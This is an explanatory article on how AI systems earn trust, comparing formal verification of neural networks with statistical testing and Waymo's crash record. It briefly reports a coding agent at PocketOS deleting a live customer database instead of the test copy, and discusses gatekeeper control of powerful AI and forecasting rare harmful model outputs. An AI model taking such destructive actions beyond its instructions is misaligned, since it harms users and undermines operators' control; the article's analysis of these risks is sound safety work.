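| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Images, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Images in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Images, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

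The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every problem on the largest network, VGGNet-16, but left 77 open on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems allowed only one pixel to change, while every transformer problem allowed all of them to change, and the transformer benchmark's proposers had removed the problems that a simple verifier could solve. A claim that researchers have "verified a network with 138 million parameters" therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs and which property the proof covered.

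Counterexamples also need careful interpretation. For safeNLP, the researchers turned each sentence and a number of its paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space and drew the smallest box containing them. The verifier had to show that the network gives every point in the box the same classification. Many points in the box correspond to no sentence, so the 662 counterexamples do not prove that anyone could type something the network would misclassify.

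Networks that verifiers can prove robust also tend to be less accurate. One benchmark used image classifiers trained specifically to be provable. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value labelled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it would keep the right label under such changes for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, roughly 3% of the brightness range, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Singh (2025) describes how developers can use such analysis during training to push a network towards the properties they want, but with accuracies this low, many developers would prefer a more accurate network without the proof.

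### Wrong answers and rounding errors

A verifier is a complicated program and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. Agate had 955, mostly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and the winner had one. These counts include both violations reported without a valid counterexample, which waste developers' time, and proofs of false claims, which could put an unsafe system into use.

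False proofs are also harder to catch. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that shows it. If no tool finds such an input, a false proof earns full points. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, against 123 for α,β-CROWN, and nobody found a counterexample. ACT may have been right every time, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The benchmark's proposers also warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers, because they removed most of the problems with known counterexamples.

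Two benchmarks address this weakness. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its makers hid from the usual search methods. The baseline tool, which runs such a search, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. The case is artificial, but it supports the main argument for proof, which is that even a thorough search can miss a failure. The winner's one wrong answer was also on this benchmark. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

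Most verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217, which is rounded down to 16,777,216. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. Different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, so one network can give slightly different outputs on two machines. A proof that holds by a very small margin in exact arithmetic may therefore fail for the network that people run.

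The organisers tried to limit the confusion with their 2026 rules. The input of a counterexample had to lie exactly within the stated limits, and the organisers computed its output in one fixed software environment. If the output came within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool received its points, but the organisers did not penalise other tools that had reported a proof. On a benchmark for adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 problems, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck found 17 counterexamples. The two tools must have given opposite answers at least once, but neither lost points, which the rule allows in borderline cases.

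Some tools account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor. Xie and Alanwar (2026), by contrast, state in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* that their certificates apply to the network in exact arithmetic, not to a deployed 32-bit version.

### Transformers and language models

Language models are mostly transformers, which are harder to bound than ReLU networks. A transformer's attention step, which sets how much each word influences the others, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines fit such products poorly. The input is also awkward to describe, because words do not vary continuously as brightness does. Inside the model, each word is represented by a list of numbers called its embedding. A verifier usually draws a region around this embedding that contains the embeddings of similar words.

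*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to complete language models as large as the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The method checks whether the model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), out of a vocabulary of 50,257, stays the same throughout a small region around a given input. The experiment used 50 samples for each size of region. The paper also verifies BERT-tiny, a 4.4-million-parameter model that classifies sentences. The largest models that anyone can download are thousands of times bigger than GPT-2.

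The regions in such proofs may need to be very small. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted regions that contain all the synonyms of each word, but found that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model with such regions, so they verified parts of single layers instead. Researchers often interpret a language model through a simpler stand-in network, and Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the stand-in's output can differ from that of the layer it imitates. They did this mainly for GPT-2, but also for Llama 3.2, which has about a billion parameters.

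They propose to verify the whole model block by block. The verifier would assume a set of inputs for each block, compute a set that contains all the resulting outputs, and check that this set fits inside the one it assumed for the next block. If this holds for every pair of adjacent blocks, the local proofs combine into a proof about the whole model. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the sets they could handle were still about five times too small. More computing time or retraining might close that gap. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, however, GPT-2 changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases. This is a more basic obstacle, because no verifier can prove that a prediction stays the same in cases where it changes.

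Most verifiers for language also cover only inputs of a given length, and they need more computation as the text grows. Xie and Alanwar studied models that, unlike transformers, read text one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. They trained models of one such type to judge film reviews with 83.7% accuracy. For 72.2% of the reviews, they could prove that word substitutions would not change the verdict, however many times a given stretch of other text came before the review. The models had only two layers, and obtaining the guarantee reduced their memory. After about 4,000 words of neutral text, they retained no detectable trace of the review.

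Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Standard tools must fit all of a network's weights, and the matrices that describe its bounds, on one graphics card. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapt methods from the training of large models to spread this load over several cards. This allows for bigger networks but does not in itself tighten the bounds. In September 2026, members of the group behind NeuralSAT published ZonoGPT, which works towards zonotope-like shapes suited to large GPT models.

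Most of this work on language is about whether small changes to the input alter the output. Coding agents cause a different kind of harm. An agent may delete the wrong database however the order is paraphrased, and a robustness proof would not rule this out.

### A network and the machine it controls

Verification relates more directly to harm when a network controls a physical machine, because the property to be proved can describe what the machine does, such as a car staying in its lane or a drone returning to level flight. Each output of the network changes its next input, so a proof about one output is not enough, and engineers analyse the closed loop instead. In this loop, the network reads the machine's state and chooses an action, the machine moves, and the network reads the new state. The main tool is reachability analysis, which computes for each step a set that contains every state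 the machine could be in.

Suppose a network steers a car that is x metres from the centre of its lane. At each step the network shifts the car by u metres and the wind shifts it by w, so the new offset is

x′ = x + u + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1

Suppose also that a verifier has proved, for every x from −1 to 1, that u differs from −0.6x by at most 0.1. Then x′ differs from 0.4x by at most 0.2. A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within 0.6 metres after one step, 0.44 after two and 0.376 after three, and this bound approaches a third of a metre. Engineers call the range from −1 to 1 invariant because a car that starts a step inside it also ends the step inside it. One calculation therefore covers all future steps.

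As in the earlier example, crude bounds would not be enough to prove this result. If the verifier recorded only that u lies between −0.7 and 0.7, it would have to allow for a car at 1 metre steering a further 0.7 metres outwards, and the limit after one step would be 1.8 metres. The proof works because it takes into account how the network's steering depends on the car's position.

Small losses of this kind can also grow from step to step. Xie and Alanwar describe a two-variable system whose state rotates and shrinks by about 15% at each step, while a disturbance of size up to ε acts on it. The true state stays within about 4.7ε of zero. But if the verifier encloses the possible states in an upright box, it needs a larger box after every rotation, and the bound grows by a factor of about 1.2 per step. After 50 steps the bound exceeds 22,000ε, which is too large to be useful. Disks avoid the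 problem because a rotated disk fits inside a disk of the same size. Much of the skill in reachability analysis is in choosing shapes that suit the motion.

VNN-COMP contains several problems of this type. One benchmark requires invariant sets for control tasks with two to six state variables, and three tools solved all 12 problems. Another concerns whether a controller keeps a drone stable as it moves in a vertical plane, and uses a second small network to model the physics of flight. Two tools solved all 80 of its problems. These results guarantee behaviour over time, but only for systems that can be described by a few numbers.

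A complete vehicle has too many parts for a single analysis, so engineers divide the work through assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that each part meets its obligations if the other parts meet theirs, and then combine the results. In the lane example, the proof for the steering network might assume that the camera system reports the offset to within 0.1 metres. The error adds at most 0.06 metres to each shift, so a car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within 0.66 metres after one step, and the proof still holds. The verifier now has to cover reported offsets of up to 1.1 metres, and the camera's engineers must then show that its error stays within 0.1 metres.

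Nobody has an exact description of everything a camera may see, which makes it hard to prove how a system that relies on one will behave. A VNN-COMP benchmark for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway avoids this problem by replacing the camera with a network that generates runway images. The network takes two numbers for the aircraft's position and heading and two more for changes in the surroundings, so the verifier has to cover four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The proof applies only to images the network can generate, and a real taxiway may look different from them.

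### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from controllers to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes building safety guarantees from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If the world model includes probabilities, the certificate may give an upper limit on the chance of harm.

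The lane example has all three parts. The equation for x′ and the limit on the wind form the world model, the specification requires the car to stay within 1 metre of the centre, and the verifier shows that it does. The certificate no longer applies if gusts can move the car by more than 0.1 metres in one step.

Under the proposal, a large AI model can suggest a plan or a controller, and the verifier needs to check only the suggestion, so nobody has to understand the model's internals. A capable but unreliable model could then be useful, since its errors would fail the check. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted this idea in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. In the programme, AI is meant to help experts write the world models and find the proofs. A "gatekeeper" built from these parts would then determine what a more powerful system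 may do in a particular application.

Of the three parts, the verifier has advanced most visibly. In the competition, tools settled thousands of questions automatically, and one of the best tools was largely the work of an AI model. Comparably rigorous world models exist mainly where the physics is well known. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers networks that predict how to run an electricity grid, and it includes the equations of power flow. The verifier checks whether the predictions would break limits on voltage, generation or line load when demand varies around a known pattern. The winning tool proved 62 of the 69 properties and refuted six. No similar set of equations exists for an assistant that handles a company's email, and verification results so far give no such guarantee for a general-purpose AI model.

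### Proofs about code that AI writes

Developers can avoid many of these difficulties by proving properties of a program that an AI model has written, rather than of the model itself. A program in an ordinary language follows explicit rules, which verifiers have handled for decades. The proof concerns only the finished text, so it holds regardless of how the model produced the program. Once developers have proved the program correct, they can run it any number of times without using the model again.

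Recent experiments concern GPU kernels, short programs that carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics card. Kernels suit this method well because they are small, their speed matters a great deal, and each has an exact reference, the mathematical operation it should perform. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model writes both a kernel and a proof. Established tools then check that the kernel computes the right result and accesses only the memory it should. One of these tools is Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows.

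The experiment gave each model up to five valid attempts at each of 30 kernels. Opus-5-fast produced roughly twice as many fully verified kernels as GPT-5-fast. The checks ran on a single workstation without a graphics card, and the whole set took about 9 hours for Opus-5-fast and 14 for GPT-5-fast. The researchers chose the 30 kernels from those that their tools could express, so the success rate does not apply to kernels in general.

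*LARK* (2026) also uses Lean to check kernels and shows how much the effort varies. When the model GLM 5.3 wrote 12 kernels in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's graphics cards, ten passed and two ran out of budget. GPT-6 Luna completed only three of the same 12. GLM 5.3 read an average of about 315 million tokens for each kernel it completed, far more than it would need to write a kernel without a proof. That much computation may be acceptable for a kernel that millions of people will use, but hardly for a script that someone runs once.

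A proof of this sort also doesn't show that running the program is a good idea. Suppose a developer had proved that a deletion tool removes the database it is told to remove and nothing else. The agent at PocketOS acted on the live system when the user meant the test copy. With that tool, it would still have deleted the customers' data, even though the tool would have worked as proved.

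## The view that systems should earn trust through testing and operation

Testing can show whether an agent will use a deletion tool on the wrong database, which a proof about the tool can't establish. Testers give the agent a realistic task in a copy of a company's systems, watch what it does and inspect any damage. They don't need a mathematical description of the company or a complete list of forbidden outcomes. Someone who sees a car soak a pedestrian, for example, will recognise the harm even if no requirement mentions splashing.

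People who favour testing mainly argue that a test, though it covers fewer cases than a proof, takes place in conditions close to those where the system will work. Testing also exercises the whole system at once, including problems such as dirty sensors and slow networks that a model of the system may omit. Developers can proceed in stages, from simulators to closed tracks to a few streets, and expand the system's use as the record grows. How much the record establishes depends largely on the amount of testing and operation and the number of failures.

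### What a record without failures shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers want to know which values of p would make a perfect record implausible, and by convention they draw the line at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

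p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 such trials, the limit is 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only 4.9% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but testers cannot tell from this record. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials without a failure. The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. The rule also works with hours or miles of operation in place of trials.

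Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit with a different argument. An observer who at first treats all failure rates as equally plausible, and then sees t hours without a failure, should put the chance of a further s hours without failure at t/(t + s). On this evidence alone, a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting another year.

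Both results assume that the trials resemble later use and do not share a hidden cause of failure. Cars in one fleet run the same software, so a single fault can stop them all. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go suddenly stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. The service had reported more than 118 million driverless miles two months earlier, but those miles provided little evidence about a fault that nothing had yet triggered.

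### Targets too strict to test

Designers of critical aircraft systems often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system meets this target. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would cut that to about 34 years, but that many copies might be too expensive.

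Butler and Finelli calculated similar figures at NASA for a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, 1993). Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy of the software, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether developers could save time by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended such trends for six programs and found that the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take from tens of thousands to 680,000 years to appear. The remaining bugs take longer to appear because each repair removes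 the one that was easiest to find.

The obstacle to testing is the number of decisions a system makes. A program that receives one input a day makes so few that testers could check it against the same target in about 1.3 years, at a tenth of a second per test. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and cars and busy software agents are closer to that rate.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Measurement is still worthwhile. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showed that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and warned that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In practice, engineers need to determine which harms occur often enough to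 be measured.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the rule of three to driverless cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles in the year the paper used, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was less deadly than the average. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

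Even a fleet with half the average death rate would probably fail this test. It would have 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles, and only a 22% chance of having none.

Injuries are much more common, so a fleet needs fewer miles to show an improvement. If human drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles, they would have about 40 in 10 million miles. A fleet that has only ten over that distance can already show a large improvement.

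### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo has now driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's calculation required. By the end of June 2026, Waymo reports, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
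|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row represents roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with the about 1,020 that human drivers would have had. The difference is too large to be due to chance, so the dispute is over the human benchmark.

Waymo's crash data comes from reports it must file under federal rules, and includes crashes that other drivers caused. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. They cover only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Waymo adjusts these figures to give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 32% of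 injury crashes to the police.

Without that second adjustment, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The airbag comparison, which makes no such correction, also shows a reduction, of 82%.

Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. Dividing crashes by total miles for humans, but counting every crash that involves a Waymo car, therefore makes the Waymo cars look almost twice as bad as they are. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both human drivers and its own cars.

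The human benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk and exhausted drivers as well as old cars. Streetsblog (2026) objects that the human average is far too low a standard. Waymo replies that comparison with the average shows what its cars change on today's roads, which is fair but does not address whether the standard is high enough. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re and covering 25 million miles. Its cars led to 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent car models, and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

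### Replication and criticism

Waymo's staff wrote much of the research behind these figures, as Gizmodo points out, including the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). This makes an outside check especially valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), took the opposite approach to the reporting problem in *Rise of the machines*. They left the human figures as the police recorded them and removed from the driverless cars' record the bumps that nobody would normally report.

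The study began with 977 incidents involving driverless and supervised test cars from several companies between July 2021 and December 2024. Excluding cases on private land, cases under manual control and events that were not crashes left 736. The researchers read the written account of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or possibly yes for only 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and they ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

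The study confirms the direction of Waymo's result, but the size of the advantage depends on the method. The Drive reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% higher than for humans in Austin, on a small sample. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies measure different outcomes, and the IIHS team compared Waymo with drivers across whole urban areas, whereas Waymo gives dense districts extra weight. If Waymo's cars spent more time in those districts, the IIHS method would understate their advantage. The IIHS study is also not fully independent, because both studies need mileage data that only Waymo publishes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal monitoring.

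Comparing self-driving cars with a different group of human drivers can reverse the result. A report on New York found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire fleet but a higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, calls that claim wrong. Waymo says no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers cover the necessary range of outcomes.

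Crash counts also miss some dangerous behaviour. Understanding AI's review covered 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo car was involved and someone was hurt or an airbag opened. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and from some other direction in most of the rest. But in October 2025 a Waymo car that was not qualified for freeways strayed onto one and stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp. A driver who swerved around it struck a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo car, and the company's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes without such contact.

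Injury rates don't capture dangerous driving that hurts no one, such as Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over this in December 2025, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin nevertheless passed a stopped school bus with its stop arms out, after a remote agent answered "No" to a prompt from the car, the NTSB reports. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

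### Waymo's record on deaths

At least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars by June 2026. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of cars at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the other cars. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that nobody blamed the Waymo. In September 2025 a motorcyclist rode into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, and the impact threw the rider into the path of another car. In August 2026, after the period the figures cover, a man in Dallas died after a driver struck him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

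Whether this record is free of failures depends on which fatal crashes count as failures. If only deaths that the Waymo car caused count, there may have been none, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the average that Kalra and Paddock used. A fair comparison would then also have to exclude crashes that human drivers did not cause. If every fatal crash counts regardless of fault, as in Waymo's injury figures, there were two failures, and the upper limit rises to 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than double the average.

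The average is also a poor comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways, and counts a death once however many vehicles were involved. So the data do not show whether Waymo's cars are more or less deadly than human drivers on the same streets. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* reports that the company has backed away from a claim that it is already reducing them.

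In the same article Philip Koopman, a longtime researcher on the safety of driverless cars, says the necessary distance is a billion miles. A fleet with the average death rate would cause about 11 deaths over that distance, and a count of five or fewer would show with 95% confidence that a fleet was doing better. But a fleet with half the average rate would have a count that low only a little more than half the time. Even a billion miles might therefore not be enough unless the cars are much safer than average, which they may be. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. The fleet has since grown, which has shortened that time considerably.

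Serious injuries offer the best available hint about deaths. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small count, but even the upper end of its 95% range, just under nine, would be an 85% reduction. Waymo adds that its cars do not speed, drink or get distracted, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. But the two known deaths may account for most of the three crashes, so the numbers are too small to show whether deaths have fallen as much.

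Much of the public argument mixes up these outcomes. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, stresses the uncertainty and notes that driverless cars make mistakes people would not, such as driving into floodwater. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that what matters is how often each kind of mistake happens, and that Waymo's cars endanger people 80 to 90% less often on many measures. The reply is convincing on injuries in the cities and streets where Waymo has driven, but it does not extend to deaths, or to freeways, where about a quarter of human driving takes place.

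### Reaching rare failures faster

Waiting for rare events on the road is slow, and each one may hurt someone, so testers create them. A scenario library is a collection of situations, such as a child running out from behind a parked car, that testers can replay with different speeds, distances and weather. Varying five quantities with ten values each produces 100,000 versions, which is too many for a track but manageable in a simulator. Developers can also hold a system to a higher standard than the average driver. In its collision-avoidance tests, Waymo compares its cars with a modelled driver who is sober and watching the hazard.

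Some of the test scenarios come from real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the collision, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results suggest that the system could prevent many crashes caused by human error. This method can't identify crashes that only a driverless car would cause, because every case was originally a crash between human drivers.

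Adaptive stress testing uses a search program to find failures in simulation. The program controls disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of other aircraft. It receives a reward when the system fails, and a larger one when the disturbances were plausible. Over many runs it learns which sequences of disturbances cause failures. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues used the method in 2015 to look for near-collisions that a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system would fail to prevent.

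Suppose a car leaves the road only if its camera drops out five times in a row, and each dropout has a 1 in 100 chance. The probability of the sequence is 0.01^5, or one in 10 billion, so random simulation would almost never produce it. A stress test could find it within a few thousand runs, because the search can add a third dropout when the car drifts after two. But finding the failure does not show how often it will happen.

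Importance sampling provides that estimate. The testers raise the chance of a dropout to 1 in 2, so that the full sequence occurs in 1 run out of 32. They then give each failure a weight that undoes the change:

(0.01 / 0.5)^5 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁹

Testers would expect about 100 failures in 3,200 runs. Multiplying 100 by the weight and dividing by 3,200 gives the correct failure probability, 10⁻¹⁰, with an error of around 10%. Ordinary simulation would need a trillion runs for the same precision. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously at the moments that matter most, and reported that this made evaluating an automated car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

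The answer, however, now depends on what the testers believe about dropouts. Suppose glare causes them, so that after the first dropout each of the next four has a chance of 1 in 2. The true probability is then 0.01 × 0.5^4, or about 1 in 1,600, which is 6 million times the estimate. More simulation would not correct this, and the testers would have to measure how dropouts cluster in real cameras. The method can also miss a second route to failure that the altered probabilities make less common, and the calculated error can still be small.

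### Rare harms from language models

Developers of language models have the same difficulty on a larger scale. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10 million requests, a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce 100 harmful answers daily. A test with 10,000 requests would almost certainly find none, and by the rule of three, developers could conclude only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000.

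A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, so testers can often calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for the model to produce it. If a harmful answer has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the whole answer has a chance of about one in a million. Testers who only recorded the model's answers would probably never see it and would judge the request safe.

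*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) builds on this idea. The researchers measured the probability of a harmful response to each request in a modest sample, then examined how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. In a simplified example, the largest probability might be one in a million among 100 requests and one in 100,000 among 1,000. If that trend continued, the worst of 100,000 requests would produce the harmful response once in 1,000 attempts. The actual method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate rare floods. Its forecasts covered behaviours such as help with dangerous chemistry and held up for as many as 1,000 times more requests than the sample contained.

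Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare for ordinary sampling to find. Importance sampling concentrates on inputs likely to produce the output, while the other method extrapolates from the model's internal activity. Both outperformed ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. The models were small, and the researchers had an exact description of the input distribution.

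Developers of public services have no such description. A forecast based on ordinary office requests will miss a type of request that only begins to arrive after release, and the probability of one exact text does not include the probability of other harmful texts with the same meaning. Forecasting is harder still for agents, because harm depends on a whole sequence of actions and on what the tools return. The forecasts are most useful as warnings, because a steep trend gives developers good reason to delay a release, but a flat one is weaker evidence that they can go ahead.

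### When conditions change

A failure rate applies only to the mix of conditions in which it was measured. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles without a failure, and 10,000 of those miles are in snow. The upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3 per million miles overall, but 300 per million in snow. If the company moves north and a tenth of its miles are snowy, the overall limit rises to about 30 per million, a hundred times the original. Waymo's published record has this gap, since the five cities have almost no snow and the comparison leaves out freeways.

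Advocates of testing reply that developers can report results by condition and expand gradually, so that each new city adds a small amount of unfamiliar driving to a large record of familiar driving. This works if developers know which conditions matter. Snow is an obvious condition to test, but a new style of road closure is easier to overlook, as Waymo's trouble with construction zones showed.

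In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to measure how far safety evidence from one environment applies in another. They first run a system that steers by camera and record how often its estimates of its own position are wrong. They use these data to build a model in which each error rate is a range instead of a single number, and they calculate the lowest chance of safe operation within those ranges. Next they collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the error rates there fall within the original ranges. The result might be 90% confidence that the system has at least a 98% chance of operating safely. If the new images differ greatly from the old ones, the confidence falls.

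This is more informative than a guarantee that stops applying without warning. Peper and colleagues tested it on an artificial navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill, where they knew exactly how the vehicle would respond to its controls. The method also needs data from a new environment before it can be used to assess that environment, so someone has to collect the data there first, under supervision.

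### When the software changes

Strictly speaking, a new version of the software starts with no record. Waymo's fleet averaged about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If the company released new software every month and discarded the old evidence each time, no version would drive enough miles to show that its death rate was as low as the American average. A month without a death would only put an upper limit on the rate of about 18 per 100 million miles, some 16 times that average.

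Waymo pools the miles driven by all versions of its system. It says that splitting them by version would reduce statistical power, and that researchers have long combined different makers' versions of features such as automatic emergency braking. The pooled miles show how the fleet has performed so far. Concluding that today's version is equally safe also requires assuming that the updates did not make it worse. Waymo supports this assumption by checking every candidate release in simulation and by other means before it reaches the road.

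The assumption is easier to check for common harms. At its usual rate, Waymo's fleet would have about 11 injury crashes in a month, while human drivers would have 64 over the same distance. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the company would notice within weeks. But a new fault that killed someone once in 50 million miles could go unnoticed for several months and through several more updates. Old evidence keeps some of its value when developers change little and check the change closely, but it is least useful for the rarest harms.

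### Simulators and tests that a system can recognise

Simulators also have a model gap. Simulated rain may fall too evenly, or simulated pedestrians may behave too sensibly, so a car can pass a million runs without encountering the situations that matter for safety. Developers can check a simulator by running the same manoeuvres on a track and comparing the results. This is easiest for ordinary events, but developers rely on simulators mainly for rare ones.

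*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) reviews coding agents that write programs for robots and laboratory equipment. Ordinary software usually comes with tests that are easy to run after every edit, but a physical test takes up time on a robot, so simulators are often used instead. The review found that researchers rarely measure whether programs that succeed in simulation also succeed on the physical machine.

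The judge that decides whether a trial succeeded can also be wrong. In one benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, the best of 13 automatic judges had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77 at telling successful robot actions from failed ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the judge catches and the share of successes it accepts. If both shares were 77%, then after n trials with no reported failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 3/n to 3/(0.77n), or about 3.9/n. That increase is tolerable, but the false alarms are a bigger problem. A million successful trials would produce 230,000 of them, and people would have to review each one to find the real failures.

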